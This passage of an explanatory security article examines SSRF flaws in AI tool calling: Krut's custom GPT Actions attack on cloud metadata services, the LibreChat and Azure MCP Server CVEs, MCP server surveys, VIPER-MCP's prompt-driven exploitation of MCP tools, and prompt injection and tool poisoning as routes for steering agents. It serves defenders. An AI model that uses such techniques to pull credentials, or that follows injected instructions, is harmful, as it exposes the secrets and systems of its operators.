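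The January fix checked only the names of destinations. OSV's *CVE-2026-31945* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, reported on March 27 that LibreChat didn't check whether a name resolved to a private address. An attacker could enter a harmless-looking domain that pointed to the RAG API or the metadata service. The flaw affected both Actions and LibreChat's MCP connections until version 0.8.3-rc1. LibreChat's filter was weaker than Copilot Studio's, which Tenable had publicly defeated even though it already blocked this trick in 2024.

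### Azure's Metadata Security Protocol and AWS's session tokens

A cloud provider can also change the metadata service itself, so that its security no longer depends on every application filtering addresses correctly. Microsoft made such a change, called Metadata Security Protocol, generally available to Azure customers on November 19, 2025, nine days after Krut's write-up. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) lists SSRF first among the attacks the protocol addresses but doesn't mention OpenAI. No source links the release to Krut's finding, and a feature like this normally takes far longer than nine days to build and test.

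Microsoft describes a program called the Guest Proxy Agent that runs on the virtual machine. When Azure sets up the machine, the agent and the metadata service establish a shared secret. The agent then intercepts every request to the service and identifies the program and user that sent it. If they are on a list of permitted callers, the agent signs the request using the secret. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests. WireServer, the internal service that Tenable reached through Health Bot's second flaw, gets the same protection.

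With its default settings, the protocol would probably not have stopped Krut. According to Microsoft's documentation, the default leaves the metadata service open to all users on the machine, although Shaik describes access as "locked down by default". The default blocks only requests that bypass the agent. A legitimate OpenAI program sent Krut's request from OpenAI's own machine, so the request would have gone through the agent, which would have signed it under the default rules.

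Owners can replace the default with a custom allowlist of the programs and users that may reach each part of the service. If the owner left the fetching program off the list, the agent would refuse to sign its requests and the attack would fail. But if that program needed tokens for its own work, the owner would have to include it. As in the confused deputy problem Hardy described, the agent could not then distinguish the program's own requests from those an attacker caused it to make.

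A custom list also takes work. Shaik recommends running the protocol in an audit mode that records which programs use the metadata service, then building the list from those records before enforcing it. Microsoft doesn't yet support the protocol on some common systems, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Still, Microsoft now acknowledges in its documentation that "providing secrets over an unauthenticated HTTP API carries inherent risk", and that leaving owners to prevent misuse has led to mistakes at scale.

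In 2019, after the Capital One breach, AWS introduced a version of its metadata service that requires a session token. A program gets the token by sending a PUT request, a type of request for storing or changing data, and must include it in a header with every later request. An attacker who can only make a server fetch an address with GET can't get a token. Unlike the fixed value of Azure's header, the token is a secret that the service issues on request.

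Krut's attack used GET and a known header value, so in that form it would have failed against the AWS design. An attacker who could choose the method and headers and read the responses might be able to complete both steps. AWS also lets owners keep using the older version, and machines that run it remain exposed.

### SSRF in MCP servers

Much of the SSRF research on AI tools since Krut's disclosure concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that fetches a web page, and the application calls the ones the model selects. The dangerous request often comes from the machine running the MCP server, rather than from OpenAI's machine as it did with Actions, so the risk falls on whoever operates the server.

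Estimates of the share of servers vulnerable to SSRF vary widely. *Old Bug, New Delivery* (2026), a blog post, reports that the security company BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 public servers and called 36.7% potentially vulnerable. *MCP-38* cites an industry figure of up to 30%. Studies that publish their methods report much lower figures.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. A scanner looked for code that fetches an address without validating it and flagged 191 servers, or 1.33%. Kraishan checked 42 of the flagged findings by hand and judged 30 real, which lowers the estimate to about 0.95%. Since the scanner only matched patterns in code, it couldn't show that anyone could exploit a particular server. The sample also included many servers that never fetch an address supplied by a user, so the rate among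 those that do must be higher.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reported SSRF findings on 29 (7%) of the 414 live internet servers tested. When a tool accepted a web address, the test software gave it the metadata service's address. The software recorded a finding if the response contained typical metadata or took over five seconds longer than a comparison request.

In the one SSRF case Padilla describes in detail, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, cloud credentials. But a metadata service usually answers almost instantly, and a long delay can also mean that a connection attempt timed out. The delay is good evidence that the tool accepted an address it should have refused, but weaker evidence that the server could reach any credentials. Padilla retrieved no metadata, for ethical reasons,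 and describes the counts for each type of flaw as estimates.

The studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts documents into text for models, has an MCP server that fetches any address it receives. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* calls this a severe SSRF vulnerability because an attacker could extract credentials from an AWS machine that uses the older metadata service. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft rejected the company's report of a flaw in MarkItDown on the grounds that the tool was working as intended. A survey that counts every unrestricted fetching tool as vulnerable will produce a far higher figure than one that accepts Microsoft's view.

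Microsoft did accept a flaw in its Azure MCP Server, which lets AI applications manage Azure resources. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* classifies it as SSRF. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's advisory of March 10, which gives the flaw a score of 8.8. An attacker who could interact with an agent connected to the server could submit a web address in place of an Azure resource identifier. The server would then send a request to that address, possibly including its managed identity token.

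Krut had to get a request to the metadata service and bring the token back, but in this attack the server could send a token straight to the attacker's site. Blocking internal addresses would not help, because that site is on the public internet. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* recommends installing the update, restricting outgoing connections and limiting the identity's permissions. Restricting connections would not help much unless only known destinations were allowed.

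### Is there anything new about tool calling?

Krut's case can be read as an ordinary web flaw in a fashionable product. Christopher Jess of Black Duck called it a "textbook example" in comments to SecurityWeek. *MCP-38* classifies SSRF under "Traditional Web Vulnerabilities", and Tenable took a similar view of the Health Bot flaws. All the defences in the table apply equally to link previews.

Kraishan's results offer some support for this reading. The scanner found no tool poisoning, an AI-specific attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description, though it could have missed disguised instructions. Familiar mistakes, such as leaving a server open without a password, were easy to find.

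The other reading is that tool calling makes such flaws more likely or worse. The simplest argument for this is that these products exist to fetch addresses that other people choose. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, considers MCP servers particularly exposed because retrieving content is one of the most common things they do. Its examples include mcp-atlassian, a connector for Atlassian's business software with more than 4 million downloads, which had an SSRF flaw that attackers could use to run their own code. This kind of risk is not new, since a chat application might have a link preview feature that also fetches addresses supplied by strangers. But an AI application may have dozens of tools from different developers, each of whom has to get the checks right.

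Tools also return what they fetch, so an SSRF through one is usually full-read, as it was for Krut. Seeing the response makes a flaw more useful to an attacker, though it doesn't make such flaws more common. An attacker doesn't always need the response, since one exploiting the Azure MCP Server would have received the token without seeing what the tool returned.

Prompt injection is the risk that can most plausibly be called new. If an agent reads a web page or an email and then decides which address to fetch, whoever wrote that text may be able to choose the address without an account on the system. Krut's case did not involve prompt injection.

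*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts alone could trigger flaws in MCP servers. Its software first searched 39,884 code repositories for paths from a tool's input to a dangerous operation, such as sending a web request. It then wrote prompts asking an agent to use the tool and revised them until the attacker's value reached the operation and had a visible effect. This process confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. The paper's list of those with CVE numbers has 66 entries, nine of which involve SSRF.

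Agents often hindered the attacks by correcting or removing values that looked wrong, and two attacks that the researchers describe in detail took five and eight rounds of revision. Both involved other kinds of flaw, in which the attacker had to pass a strange file path or a fragment of a command. An agent has less reason to change a web address, because it looks normal. In one SSRF demonstration, the prompt asked the agent to verify that a research tool handled a particular address safely. However, the published prompts are direct requests to the agent, so they show that wording can determine the address, but not how often an agent would follow the same words hidden in a web page.

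Tool calling has not been proven to make SSRF more common. OWASP's 2021 figure for ordinary web applications, 2.72%, falls between Kraishan's estimate and Padilla's, but the three figures come from different tests on different populations. A fair comparison would apply one test to both AI tools and ordinary services that fetch addresses, which none of these studies did. The case that tool calling makes SSRF more harmful is stronger, because tools return full responses and text from strangers can influence agents. A server that checks the final address before connecting is equally protected whether a person or a model chose the address.

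### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* on September 11, 2026 that it planned to retire custom GPTs, the feature that Krut exploited, and move their users to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, files and connected apps. Most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new custom GPTs on October 26. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement, which covers most organisations that still use custom GPTs, for December 11, 2026.

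Workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until February 28, 2027. The September announcement had given February 11 as the deferred date and warned that dates might change. It told Edu customers to follow the notices in their own workspaces.

Users with personal accounts had lost the ability to create custom GPTs earlier. *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a help page from August 18 stating that Free, Go, Plus and Pro users could no longer create or publish them. They could still edit existing ones if their plan and permissions allowed. By then, someone with a new personal account could not build a custom GPT to repeat Krut's test.

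Actions don't transfer automatically when a custom GPT becomes a plugin. OpenAI tells builders to set up a replacement integration and test it before relying on the plugin. For example, a company whose custom GPT looks up orders through an Action will have to connect its order system another way.

MCP is one such route. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* explains how an outside service can verify that a connection comes from ChatGPT when ChatGPT acts as the MCP client, the side that contacts the server. It also lists one set of network addresses for requests from plugins, connectors and GPT Actions. ChatGPT will therefore keep contacting outside servers after Actions are gone, and OpenAI will still need to control where those requests can end up. None of the published accounts reports Krut's flaw in plugins or in ChatGPT's MCP connections.
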